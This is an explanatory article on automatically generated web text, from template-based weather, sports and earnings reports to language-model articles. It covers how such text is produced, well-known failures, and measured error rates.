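# Automatically generated text on the web and its effects on information quality

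## What is automatically generated web content?

Automatically generated web content is text on web pages that was written by software. Since the early 1990s, programs have turned tables of figures into weather forecasts and, later, match reports and summaries of company results. Most of the newer material comes from language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write an article about almost anything on request. Estimates of how common this text is vary with the pages sampled and the method used. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) put the share of English-language pages with signs of AI authorship at 10% in July 2026, while *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share across all languages at about 24% a month later. Neither estimate shows whether the web has become a less reliable source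 of information, because generated text can be accurate, such as a correct earnings summary, or false, such as a recommendation for a hot spring that does not exist.

### The main terms

Machine-written text is a broad term for any text that software composes, whatever the method. Natural language generation is the field of computing behind it. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, divide the field by the program's input. Data-to-text generation starts from something other than prose, such as scores, sensor readings or financial accounts. Text-to-text generation turns existing writing into new writing, such as a translation or summary. Their example of text-to-text generation is the work of Philip M. Parker, whose program compiled public information into more than 100,000 books that he offered on Amazon, including a forecast of the market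 for bathmats and scatter rugs in India.

The simplest tool for data-to-text generation is the template, a sentence that a person writes in advance with gaps that a program fills from data according to rules. Gatt and Krahmer give an example with gaps for a player, a team and a minute, which yields "Ivan Rakitic scored for Barcelona in the 4th minute." The program can produce only sentences that its makers foresaw.

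A language model, by contrast, is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes by predicting the next word or word fragment. It needs only a prompt, usually an instruction in ordinary language, rather than prewritten sentences and a table of data. AI-generated text means only the output of such a model, so a football report built from a template is machine-written but not AI-generated.

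AI-edited or mixed text is text that a person wrote in part and a language model wrote or revised in part. Researchers disagree about how to classify it. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for websites consisting mostly of AI-generated prose, and they exclude a site whose owner wrote the pages and then had a model polish them. Visokay and colleagues count generated and revised pages together as "AI-generated text", so figures from the two studies measure different things. It is also unclear how much editing a model must do for a text to belong in the mixed category. Gatt and Krahmer's list of text-to-text applications includes spelling correction, which few people would call authorship.

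Much automated publishing only distributes text that already exists. A scraper site copies articles from elsewhere, a feed bot reposts headlines, and a spam account repeats one message thousands of times. Their output is not machine-written in the sense used here. But if a program runs copied text through a language model to reword it, the result is AI-generated or AI-edited, even if every idea in it came from someone else.

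### What people use it for

News publishers adopted data-to-text generation where good records already existed. *Produção automática de texto jornalístico com IA* (Canavilhas, 2023), a chronology of automated journalism, dates many of the first cases. The business magazine Forbes began running automatic previews of company earnings in October 2011 and published 338 within half a month. The German magazine Focus started publishing automatic weather reports for every region of the country in 2016. The Swedish local newspaper group Mittmedia began with sport in 2015, because it lacked the staff to cover all the games it wanted to, and added texts about property in 2017.

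Earthquakes suit the method especially well because instruments record them immediately and readers want the news quickly. When a small one shook the area near Beverly Hills on 17 March 2014, the Los Angeles Times was the first newspaper to report it, within three minutes. Its program had put the time, place and strength into a template, as Gatt and Krahmer recount. The phrase "robot journalist" tends to hide the human role in this process. According to Canavilhas, the program, Quakebot, produced a draft that a journalist looked over.

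Outside newsrooms, the same technique produces text for people who would never have hired a writer. Communications of the ACM's *Algorithmic Authors* reproduces an automatically generated recap of a children's baseball game in Sonoma County, California, in April 2015, which uses sports-page slang to describe the winning pitcher. The article also mentions product descriptions of cars that the North Carolina company Automated Insights produced for the shopping site Edmunds.com. Programs can also write encyclopaedia stubs, which are very short entries that give only basic facts. In 2002 a volunteer's program called Rambot turned United States census tables into some 30,000 Wikipedia articles on American towns and counties.

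Much of the web text that language models generate is in how-to articles and small-business pages, which seldom have a database behind them. On one site that He and Govindan found, each car-maintenance guide opened with a stray formatting mark of the kind that language models put around computer code. They also found many AI-generated sites for contractors and clinics, from plumbers to behavioural health services, that offer little more than contact details and an appointment form. Such pages can be harmless, but Euronews (2026) reported that an AI-generated article on an Australian tour operator's website listed the non-existent Weldborough Hot Springs among the best in Tasmania for 2026, and that tourists went looking for them.

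### From weather bulletins to ChatGPT

The first step came in Canada. In *Sublanguage Engineering in the FoG System*, Kittredge, Goldberg and colleagues (1994) describe a program they had built to write marine and public weather forecasts in English and French. FoG, short for Forecast Generator, was developed from 1985 to 1989 and tested for two more years before entering regular use in 1991–92. By 1994 it produced 40% of the country's operational marine forecasts. Meteorologists still analysed the weather, but they no longer had to think much about how to phrase the result in either language. Preparing the system took a lot of work, since the developers studied more than 100,000 words of old forecasts to set up the grammar for the marine bulletins alone. FoG fell out of use in 1995, according to Arria's *FoG*, a retrospective from a company that sells this kind of software.

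Around 2010 the method spread to sports. A project at Northwestern University had produced StatsMonkey, a program that wrote baseball recaps. The Tow Center's *How Automated Journalism Works* explains that baseball was an obvious place to start because it generates so many statistics. StatsMonkey's creators founded Narrative Science, whose early customers included the Big Ten Network, a college sports broadcaster. In November 2010 a competitor, StatSheet, opened a website for each of 345 college basketball teams, with stories written entirely by software, according to eSchool News' *When the software is the sportswriter* (2010).

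These companies made it cheap to write stories for very few readers. Northwestern's student paper covered only about a quarter of the baseball team's games, according to Nieman Reports' *The Digital Landscape*. Kristian Hammond of Narrative Science told Paskin (2010), in *The Future of Journalism?*, that the aim was to supply stories that publishers no longer had the staff to write, and that each took seconds. The company produced about three million game stories in 2012 for one app that collected scores from youth teams, Hammond told American Journalism Review in *Robot Writers and the Digital Age* (2013). No newspaper could have sent a reporter to those games, so the usual worry about software replacing journalists hardly applied to them.

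The third step came in the summer of 2014, when the Associated Press, one of the world's largest news agencies, turned to automation for its stories about company earnings. It had been writing roughly 300 of these a quarter. Colford, in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, announced that software from Automated Insights, using figures from Zacks Investment Research, would raise that to as many as 4,400. By late 2015 the total was more than 4,000 a quarter, according to Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016).

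Business desks had always had to choose which companies to cover, and the software removed most of that need. White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* reports the agency's estimate that automation freed about 20% of the time its reporters had spent on earnings reports, a smaller gain than the tenfold rise in output might suggest. Nieman Lab describes a study, done with the agency's cooperation, of companies that it began to cover only after automation. More than half had received no coverage from it before, and trading in the companies' shares rose.

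On 30 November 2022, OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could instruct in plain words. The earlier programs that wrote forecasts, match recaps and earnings stories needed data and a set of rules, usually prepared by a team of engineers and writers, while ChatGPT needed only a sentence of instruction. OpenAI had already trained a sibling model, InstructGPT, to follow written instructions, but ChatGPT offered this ability in a chat window, free of charge during what the company called a research preview. Other companies soon built the same ability into tools for making websites. In April 2025, He and Govindan used two of these tools to create 84 test sites, providing little more than a name and a short description for each site and a line or so about each blog post.

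This last step let any publisher generate text cheaply on any subject, including subjects it knows nothing about. A program like FoG could issue a forecast only after someone had analysed the weather, but a language model can generate text without being given any facts. In its launch announcement, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

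### Five parts of information quality

For machine-written pages, "information quality" covers at least five separate things: accuracy, traceable sources, originality, variety, and knowing who is answerable for the text. A page can do well on one and badly on another, so the term is too loose to test without dividing it up.

Accuracy means that the statements on the page are true. With data-to-text generation, an editor can check them against the data. The Associated Press found that after testing, nearly every remaining error came from a number someone had entered wrongly. White quotes the agency's claim that automated stories contained far fewer errors than manual ones, but the agency was judging its own project and had invested in Automated Insights. Correct data also doesn't guarantee a correct sentence, because adding a single adjective can create a factual error, as James Kotecki of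 Automated Insights told Communications of the ACM. An AI-generated page often has no data set to check against, so the only way to check the Tasmanian article was to look for the springs.

A claim is traceable if a reader can find out where it came from. The automated earnings stories made their claims easy to trace. Poynter (2015) reproduces the note at the end of a story about General Electric. The note named the software company and the supplier of the figures, and linked to the full report. Such a note lets readers discover when a figure is wrong. If a page gives no sources, its readers have no way to tell whether it is correct.

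Originality concerns what a page adds to what was already available, such as new facts, first-hand reporting, or at least a fresh analysis. Outright copying adds nothing. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, 2025) lists plagiarism, along with hallucination (fluent but false or baseless statements), as a reason to distrust sites that language models wrote with little human input. Rewording is harder to judge. A template story about a small company's results repeats the company's own figures in stock phrases, yet it may be the only news report on that company all year.

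Variety is the degree to which pages on a subject differ in wording, choice of facts and point of view, so it can't be measured from a single page. Variety is not always wanted. FoG's developers planned to vary the phrasing of forecasts but gave up the idea, partly because individual forecasters insisted on one preferred form. A sailor loses nothing by reading the same words for the same wind. But someone comparing ten guides to a leaking boiler is worse off if all ten give the same advice in the same order, because reading all ten then gives no more confidence than reading one.

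The last part is whether an identifiable person or organisation takes responsibility for the text and will correct it. Canavilhas points out that automated journalism had already complicated this, because programmers and journalists often produce such articles together. Still, a newspaper that prints one has an editor and an address. He and Govindan found 18 AI-generated sites, with more than 290,000 posts in total, on narrow topics such as eggs. Each site credits all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites share one advertising account, so someone collects the money, but the bylines don't identify a real person.

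## How does a program turn data into a weather or match report?

A single template can report a goal, but a whole match report requires decisions about which goals matter, what comes first and what to call the players. Gatt and Krahmer list six tasks that many data-to-text programs perform, a division that goes back to the computer scientists Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale. Reiter's *Intro to Natural Language Generation* groups these tasks into three stages. In document planning, the program chooses the content and puts it in order. In microplanning, it groups the facts into sentences, chooses words, and names the people and things involved. In realisation, it produces grammatical text.

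People make nearly all of these decisions in advance and write them down as rules, including some too obvious to mention to a sports reporter. *Guide to Automated Journalism* (Graefe, 2016) gives the example that the baseball team with the most runs wins, even if the other team had more hits.

### One football match, step by step

Suppose that two imaginary clubs, Millbrook and Eastham, have just played each other, and that the league's data service sends the program this table:

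| | Millbrook (home) | Eastham (away) |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 3 | 2 |
| Half-time score | 0 | 2 |
| Goals (minute) | Sam Reed (58, 88), Dev Shah (71) | Tom Cole (12, 34) |
| League place before | 9th | 2nd |
| League place after | 7th | 2nd |

The program starts by choosing content. Nothing in the table is labelled a comeback, so the program has to calculate one. It sorts the five goals by minute and, after each one, subtracts the loser's goals from the winner's. For Millbrook the result runs −1, −2, −1, 0, +1. One rule then uses the lowest and the last of these numbers:

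> If the lowest number is −2 and the last is above 0, write "came from two goals down to beat".

The program would write "came from behind to beat" if the team's lowest goal difference were −1, and would end the phrase with "to draw with" if the final difference were 0. A rule based only on the half-time score would give the right answer in this match, but it would miss a two-goal deficit if a team trailed 0–2 and scored just before the break to make it 1–2.

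Other rules produce more candidate facts: Cole and Reed each scored twice, the winning goal came in the last five minutes, the winners started seven places below the losers, Millbrook climbed two places, and Eastham stayed where it was. Journalists have given each type of fact a weight, and the program keeps only facts weighted above a cut-off, which removes Eastham's unchanged position. Diakopoulos explains in *Automated Content Production* that more elaborate systems also pick an "angle" for the whole story, such as a heroic individual performance or the end of a slump.

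Next, the program puts the selected facts in order. Match reports normally open with the result, so the comeback and the score go first, followed by the goals in the order they were scored, and then the league table. Strict time order would be just as logical, but readers wouldn't learn who won until the report reached the 88th minute. Reiter raises the same question about a program that gives feedback to scuba divers, which could begin with the diver's most dangerous mistake or follow the dive from start to finish.

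If the program stopped planning here, it would write "Tom Cole scored in the 12th minute. Tom Cole scored in the 34th minute." A merging rule joins neighbouring facts that share a subject and a verb, so the two sentences become "Tom Cole scored in the 12th and 34th minutes." Another rule keeps the winning goal in a sentence of its own.

Choosing words takes calculation. A goal that leaves the scorer's team one behind gets "pulled one back", a goal that levels the score gets "equalised", and the goal that puts the winners ahead for good gets "scored the winner". Each phrase is a factual claim about the running score, so using the wrong one would be an error even if the player and the minute were right. The program also has to choose how to express numbers. The scuba program could give a diver's time at the bottom as 714.56 seconds, but "12 min" is more useful to the diver.

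By convention, a player gets his full name at first mention and his surname afterwards, so Sam Reed becomes Reed. The program should check that nobody else on the pitch has the same surname. It can also call Eastham "the visitors", since the table shows who played at home. Diakopoulos mentions using something like "the 25 year-old" for the third reference to a player, but this table has no ages.

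Last comes grammar. The program puts verbs in the past tense, turns 71 into "71st" rather than "71th", makes "minute" plural where it has merged two goals, and adds capitals and full stops. The finished report has 60 words:

> Millbrook came from two goals down to beat second-placed Eastham 3–2. Tom Cole scored in the 12th and 34th minutes to put the visitors 2–0 up by half-time. Sam Reed pulled one back in the 58th minute and Dev Shah equalised in the 71st. Reed scored the winner in the 88th. The win lifted Millbrook from ninth to seventh.

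An editor could trace every claim in the report to a cell of the table or to a calculation, but the report doesn't include a reason for the comeback. Perhaps Eastham had a player sent off, or Millbrook's manager changed the formation, but the table has no column for either. Graefe says that such programs can describe what happened but cannot explain why.

Some publishers therefore use the calculations to help reporters find stories. Diakopoulos describes Klackspark, a Swedish site that started in 2016 and set out to cover every local football match in the province of Östergötland. Its software writes summaries of about 100 words and alerts one of fourteen sports reporters when a lower-league result is unusual. After one girl scored ten goals in a game, a reporter phoned her, and his article was among the site's most popular that week.

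### Weather forecasts: FoG and SumTime

Writing a weather forecast takes the same steps, with thresholds on a scale in place of goals. Graefe mentions a program from nearly half a century ago that ranked the output of weather models by importance and described it with about eighty ready-made phrases. FoG, the Canadian forecast generator of the 1990s, had a grammar and could build its own sentences.

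A forecaster using FoG worked on a weather map rather than on the text. The program extracted the main developments from the map and arranged them in a plan that was in neither English nor French. Two sets of grammar rules, one for each language, then turned the plan into the two forecasts. Kittredge and colleagues explain that one plan was enough because Canadian forecasts in both languages follow the same conventions for ordering and combining clauses.

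The developers had to settle questions of meaning that forecasters had never needed to discuss. "Strengthen" and "increase" seem interchangeable when describing winds, but in the old forecasts "strengthen" tended to go with higher speeds. Kittredge and colleagues picked a wind speed and made the program use one word above it and the other below, which they called "legislating" the difference. They also left out some rare sentences, such as one about winds being higher in fjords, because the program would have needed a lot of meteorological reasoning to know when to use them. Users later pressed for some of this information, since sailors need to know about unexpectedly strong winds in Arctic fjords.

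Forecasters also kept changing how they wrote, and each office had its own habits, so the developers had to maintain local versions. This may be what ended FoG. Reiter, who joined the company behind FoG in 1993, writes for Arria that it ended in 1995 largely because the weather service's own staff could not modify it and had to go through the company for every change.

SumTime, a later University of Aberdeen project in which Reiter took part, dealt with marine forecasts and focused on word choice. In one example, the program received seven wind readings. The wind was blowing at 18 knots from the south-south-west at six in the morning, weakened and turned through the day, and was down to 6 knots with no fixed direction by midnight. The program wrote, "SSW 16-20 GRADUALLY BACKING SSE THEN BECOMING VARIABLE 10 OR LESS BY MIDNIGHT." ("Backing" means turning anticlockwise.) Three professional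 forecasters given the same readings all ended with "by late evening" instead.

The program's phrase was a deliberate choice. The project had compared forecasts with the data behind them to find out what writers meant by expressions such as "by evening", and found that people used them differently. Arria's *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data* recommends words that most people interpret in the same way. Nearly everyone agreed that "by midnight" meant 0000.

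Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005), in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, then asked whether users preferred forecasts generated by the program SumTime. According to Reiter's *NLG Evaluation*, the researchers took five sets of weather data, each with a forecast by a different human forecaster, and prepared three texts for each set: the human forecast, SumTime's forecast, and a hybrid in which SumTime worded the content chosen by the human forecaster. Regular readers of marine forecasts (72 or 73; Reiter gives both figures) saw two of the three texts for a data set and chose which was easier to read, more accurate and more appropriate.

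| Comparison | Question | Chose the program's wording | Chose the human text | Saw no difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime against human | More appropriate | 43% | 27% | 30% | 0.021 |
| SumTime against human | More accurate | 51% | 33% | 15% | 0.011 |
| SumTime against human | Easier to read | 41% | 36% | 23% | above 0.1 |
| Hybrid against human | More appropriate | 38% | 28% | 34% | above 0.1 |
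| Hybrid against human | More accurate | 45% | 36% | 19% | above 0.1 |
| Hybrid against human | Easier to read | 51% | 17% | 33% | below 0.0001 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if readers had no real preference. The team predicted in advance that readers would find SumTime's texts more appropriate and the hybrids easier to read. Because there were two predictions, the team halved the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. Both predictions held. Reiter does not count the accuracy result as significant, despite its low p-value, because nobody had predicted it.

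The hybrid has the same content as the human forecast, so only the wording can explain why three times as many readers found it easier to read. When SumTime also chose the content, its advantage in readability nearly disappeared, which suggests that the program was better at phrasing a forecast than at choosing its content. The evidence is modest because the test used only five data sets, experts working on the project recruited the readers through their own contacts, the order of the texts was not random, and the researchers were testing their own system.

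People also don't always make the best decisions with the format they prefer. Reiter's BabyTalk project summarised data from intensive care units for premature babies. In a test, 35 medical staff had three minutes per case to choose a treatment using a human-written summary, a computer-generated summary or a graph. They liked the graph best, but their decisions averaged 0.33 with it, compared with 0.34 with the computer summary and 0.39 with the human one, on a scale from −1 to 1.

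### Company earnings at the Associated Press

A program needs to make even fewer decisions to report company results than to report a football match. It compares the profit or loss per share with the average forecast, and the difference determines the verb and very often the headline. Graefe reproduces a story on Apple that the Associated Press published in January 2015. Apple earned $3.06 per share against an average forecast of $2.60, so the program wrote that its results "surpassed Wall Street expectations". Inventure Foods, a small snack maker, lost 13 cents per share in 2016 when analysts expected a profit of 3 cents, so its results "missed" expectations. Both stories compare profit with the forecast before giving revenue, and end with the share price.

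Increasing output from about 300 such stories a quarter (about 400, according to Nieman Lab, 2016) to more than 3,000 by January 2015 required further work on the software. In the interview that White published, the editor in charge said testing had turned up "a fair number of errors", which the agency and its two suppliers then fixed. The agency later added descriptions of each business and the companies' own forecasts.

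Lou Ferrara, then a senior manager at the agency, told Graefe that the share of earnings stories with errors fell from about 7% to about 1%, though this is the agency's own figure. The number of faulty stories may still have risen slightly, because 7% of 300 stories is 21 and 1% of 3,000 is 30. Graefe found thousands of corrected stories with a web search, but most of the mistakes were minor, such as the wrong location for a company's headquarters.

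The expansion let researchers measure how routine news coverage affects a market. This is normally very hard, because a company in the news has usually done something newsworthy, and investors may be reacting to the event rather than to the article. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu saw that the Associated Press had created something close to an experiment. The agency extended its coverage because software was cheap, not because small companies had become more interesting (Simmons, 2017). It also phased the stories in from October 2014, so the researchers could compare companies that already had them with others that were still waiting or never got them. The stories contained only public facts and were published a few hours after the company's own announcement.

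Simmons reports that the researchers studied 2,433 companies, with a median market value of $250 million. After automated coverage began, trading in a company's shares in the two days around its results rose by 11% on average. The market also became deeper, meaning that investors could buy or sell more shares without moving the price. *I, Robot Journalist*, the Foster School of Business' account of the published version, gives the same 11% but puts the number of companies at 2,268. The estimated increase in trading had fallen from 38% in an early draft, according to Nieman Lab.

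The extra trading probably came from private investors, since professionals read the figures within seconds of their release and the stories did not make prices adjust any faster. DeHaan told Simmons that more trading is not a benefit in itself, because inexperienced investors might overreact and make prices jump about, but the study found no sign of this. Although the agency helped the researchers, it's hard to see how it could have influenced the share data. On balance, this is good evidence that a story with no original reporting can still be useful, at least to people who would not otherwise have seen the numbers. It also means that errors are more serious, since some readers evidently act on what they read.

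### Why template systems fail

The best-known failures have different causes, and a better writing program would not have prevented all of them, because sometimes the data are wrong before they arrive. On 22 June 2017, Quakebot, the Los Angeles Times program that turns alerts from the US Geological Survey into stories, reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Isla Vista, on the Californian coast, that had happened in 1925. The newspaper announced that it had deleted an automated tweet and that the official alert had been incorrect (iMediaEthics, 2017). It also updated the story to explain that a software bug had caused the alert and that people in Los Angeles would have felt such a quake before any notification arrived.

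Quakebot worked as intended, but its makers had given it no way to check the alert. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* adds that no seismologist had reviewed the alert and that it gave the earthquake a future date, 29 June. A rule rejecting alerts with future dates would have stopped the story.

In May 2015, waves from large earthquakes off Alaska and Japan set off automatic sensors in Northern California, and USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* lists three false alerts that followed, with magnitudes from 4.7 to 5.5. According to Graefe, Quakebot wrote a story about each one, and an editor published them without checking. He suggests comparing alerts with social media, because people who feel an earthquake post about it at once. USGS counted zero relevant tweets per minute for each of the three false alerts. Sports data can also be wrong, since coaches often enter the figures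 for lower-division college games themselves.

In other cases the numbers are genuine but the program lacks a fact needed to interpret them. Netflix announced its quarterly results on 15 July 2015, the day its shares began trading after a seven-for-one split. Shareholders now had seven shares for each one they had held before, each worth about a seventh as much. The Associated Press reported that the company had earned 6 cents per share against a forecast of 32 cents, and so had missed expectations. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* pointed out that day that the 6 cents counted the new shares and the 32 cents the old ones. Fortune (2015) gives the old forecast as 28 cents. Either forecast divided by seven is below 5 cents, so Netflix had done better than analysts expected.

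The share price figure was wrong for the same reason. Business Insider's *Humans* quotes the agency as writing that Netflix shares "have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year". The new price was about $98, so a 71% fall implies a starting price of roughly $340. But that was the price of an old share, equivalent to less than $49 for a new one, so the shares had doubled in value.

Ferrara told Splinter that the agency did not yet know the source of the error and that it was no different from a human mistake. Graefe later attributed it to the software's failure to account for the split. Ferrara was partly right, because a person also made a mistake about the same split. In Liedtke's *Correction*, the agency admitted that its human-written story on Netflix had placed the split in the previous week. But the software's mistake was worse, because a business reporter who saw one of the year's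 best-performing shares apparently down 71% would probably have asked why. Graefe recommends that programs detect such extreme values and send the story to an editor. The agency could also have stored a split factor for every company, but only if someone had thought of splits in advance.

The third cause is the templates themselves. In August 2023 the newspaper chain Gannett began using a service called Lede AI to report school sports in several American cities. A Columbus Dispatch story about a boys' soccer match contained the code labels for "winning team mascot" and "losing team mascot" instead of the mascots' names, as Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reported. Another story called a football game a "close encounter of the athletic kind". Bend Bulletin's *Gannett halts AI-written sports recaps after readers mocked the stories* (2023) mentions a scoreboard that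 was "in hibernation" in the fourth quarter.

No language model was involved in the errors in Gannett's match reports, although newspapers described them as a failure of artificial intelligence. In On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, Jay Allred, a co-founder of Lede AI, explained that the company's system sorts games into scenarios, such as a blowout or a late comeback, and fills in templates that people have written and checked. The missing mascots came from bugs in code that the company had written specially for Gannett. A person had written the odd phrase "close encounter of the athletic kind", which had been in the database for years. The programme's presenter found more than 140 articles from a single year with that phrase or a close variant on Allred's own local news site in Ohio.

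So one awkward joke appeared again and again because it fitted a common type of game. The repetition was easier to miss for readers of one local site than for people comparing newspapers across the chain. KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* lists papers in Kentucky, Arizona, Florida and Wisconsin with similar stories, many with identical wording. Gannett paused the service in every market that used it. It did not answer when Axios asked whether its newsrooms had reviewed the stories before publication.

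This was the easiest of the three failures to prevent and repair. A program can search a finished story for leftover labels in a fraction of a second, and Allred's company deleted the phrases that readers had mocked. The Netflix error was harder to foresee and could have done far more harm. The story was fluent and looked normal, so readers were more likely to act on it than on one with a missing mascot.

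### Who still uses these systems

A mid-2017 survey of fourteen news agencies, cited by Diakopoulos, found that eleven were already automating stories or developing the means to do so, mostly for finance and sport. Bloomberg had been generating news alerts for its financial terminals for more than a decade, and Reuters used automation for its daily market reports. The Washington Post used it to cover the 2016 Olympics and local football, while Le Monde in France and the Finnish broadcaster Yle used it for election results. An Associated Press executive told Nieman Lab of a goal to automate 80% of the agency's output by 2020, but a spokeswoman later conceded that this was probably unrealistic.

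It is much harder to say who still relies on templates in 2025 and 2026. Software companies have often kept their customers' names confidential, as two of them told Graefe, and public labels do not reliably distinguish templates from language models. The Dispatch called its template reports "AI-generated" in correction notes, so a similar label on a match report in 2026 could mean a template, a language model or both.

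Templates are most likely still used for market alerts, earthquake reports and other short texts in which the numbers have to be right and readers don't mind repetition. This is a guess based on what such publishers need, because there are no reliable counts of current users. A language model could turn the Millbrook table into livelier prose, but it might also add a red card that was never shown. A publisher that sends out thousands of reports without reading them therefore has good reason to prefer templates, which produce duller sentences that match the data.

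## What changes when a language model writes the page?

A language model generates text without hand-written rules for details such as comebacks or surnames. It splits the prompt into words and word fragments, calculates a probability for each one that could come next, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The lecture *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs* (Dušek, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that begins "Skies will be mostly". The candidates for the next word include "cloudy", "clear" and "overcast", and the most likely one has a probability of 0.65.

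Anything in the prompt changes these probabilities. If the prompt includes the Millbrook table and the model has already written "Reed scored the winner in the", then "88th" should be by far the most likely continuation. But "89th" still has a small probability, whereas a template program copies the minute from the table and can't write any other number.

Training does not fully solve this problem. Dušek points out that a model first learns to reproduce its training text one word at a time, and nothing in that process checks whether a sentence is correct. Later training rewards plausible answers, and favors giving an answer over giving none. His account is too sweeping for mathematics and programming, where developers can reward answers that pass a computer check, but no such check exists for an article about hot springs. According to *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the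 field, the trade-off between the accuracy of rules and the fluency of models applies to neural networks in general, the family of programs that includes language models.

### Four ways to make an article

The risk of error depends on what the publisher puts in the prompt. The most cautious method is to include the data that the article will report. For example, *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) includes a prompt that contains team and player statistics from a basketball game, with instructions to summarize the game and stay faithful to the statistics. An editor can then check the article against the data, as with a template story. The usual errors are numbers given to the wrong player, bad arithmetic, and details that aren't in the data.

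With retrieval, software first searches the web or an archive and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. The article then depends on how good those passages are. The search may return an outdated page, or two pages about different people with the same name, and the model may fill any gaps from its training. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) tries to prevent this with two prompts. One instructs a model to answer by copying from the supplied text, and the other has a model review the answer and ask for the removal of anything that came from elsewhere. This should keep the article close to its sources, but the article would also repeat their mistakes.

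A publisher can also paste in another site's article and ask a language model for a new version. The new version takes all its facts from a single source, so it repeats that source's errors, and rewording can add more. The nearest evidence comes from summaries. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their source. A language model suggested possible errors, and the people who reviewed them found inconsistencies in 128 summaries. Even a careful reader who compares a rewritten article with the original may therefore miss a changed fact.

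The cheapest method is to give the model only a title. The model then relies on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date, and the publisher has nothing to check the facts against. He and Govindan's test sites came close to this, with a line or so of instruction per blog post.

### Why a short prompt can't supply a long article

Suppose an editor in Millbrook gives a model this 30-word instruction:

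> Write an 800-word report of Millbrook's 3–2 home win over Eastham. Millbrook were two goals down at half-time. Sam Reed scored twice, including the winner, and Dev Shah scored once.

The instruction contains about half a dozen facts. The 60-word template report used nearly all the facts in a larger table, but the new article has to be 800 words long. Readers of an article that long will expect to learn how Reed scored, who passed to him, how large the crowd was and what the manager said afterwards.

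A model's output depends on the prompt, the numbers set inside the model during training, and usually a random choice among likely words. If the model can search, the results become part of the prompt. So any fact in the article that the editor didn't supply, and that the model can't work out from what the editor did supply, must come from training, come from a search or be invented. Training data won't include a match played yesterday, and a search may find nothing about a small club. The model can then pad the article or invent details, such as an attendance of 1,204 or a header by Reed from a corner.

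Human reporters also go beyond the statistics, but they have other sources. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) found that about 40% of the content of human-written basketball reports could not be matched directly to the game's statistics. A model trained on such reports learns to include this kind of detail even when it has no source for it.

An article that a model writes from only a title may still be accurate. The procedure for bleeding a radiator hardly changes, and training text probably explains it many times, so a good model may well write 800 correct words from the title "How to bleed a radiator". The risk of error is greatest for recent or local events and for details such as prices, quotations and opening hours.

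An invented statement can also be true by luck. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) discusses a program that named a basketball team's next opponent although it had no fixture list. Thomson and Reiter count such a sentence as an error only if it is false, because they think readers care more about the truth than about the program's input. Other researchers count any statement the data do not support as an error, which makes error rates hard to compare.

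### Early tests of writing from data

Most of the measurements concern the first method, because testers can compare the text with the table. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) trained neural networks on about 4,900 professionally written basketball reports, each paired with the game's statistics. These networks were far smaller than today's language models and learned only from those reports. A second program extracted factual claims from the generated text and checked them against the statistics. About 99% of the claims matched in text from a simple template, compared with 47% to 72% in text from the networks. One generated report wrongly described the Houston Rockets as outrebounding the Rockets, 49–49, and as having a home crowd in Salt Lake City.

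The template's score made it look somewhat better than it was. As printed in the paper, its last sentence always gave the two teams' next opponents as the Dallas Mavericks and the Bulls, whatever the real fixtures were. The score didn't reflect this because the statistics didn't cover future games. Wiseman and colleagues also tried a collection of fan-written reports that averaged about 800 words, but all their networks did so badly on it that they set it aside. They attributed the poor results partly to the many reports that focused on things outside the statistics.

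Thomson and Reiter paid three people who follow basketball to mark every mistake in 21 complete basketball reports from three neural systems, including the one from 2017. The reports averaged 289 words and contained 418 errors in total, about 20 per report or one for every 14 or 15 words. Of these errors, 184 were wrong numbers and 105 were wrong names.

By 2024 general-purpose language models could do the same work without special training. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Reference-Based Metrics*, gave four of them newly collected data and asked for weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health charts and short descriptions of things listed in a database. The prompt told the models not to add extra information. Human checkers found that three small open models, which anyone can download, averaged 2.6 to 3.9 errors per text, and that 76% to 86% of their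 texts contained at least one error. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 averaged 1.4 errors per text, and 61% of its texts contained at least one.

The kind of error depended on the data. The weather forecasts, which were the longest texts, averaged more than eight errors each. With the short database entries, the models rarely contradicted the data but added about one and a half uncheckable statements per text. They apparently added these to fill out the text when there was little to report, despite the instruction.

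### The newest error rates

Two years later, *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. The table gives the average number of errors per text, as counted by another language model, GPT-5.1. GPT-4.1 is a commercial model from OpenAI, and Qwen3-32B is an open model. The third model is less than a tenth the size of Qwen3-32B, but Song and colleagues trained it for these five tasks on texts written by a larger model.

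| Type of text | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Small specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database description | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Ice hockey report | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Health chart caption | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Weather forecast | 0.76 | 2.53 | 4.47 |
| Phone description | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Average of the five | 0.57 | 1.02 | 1.17 |

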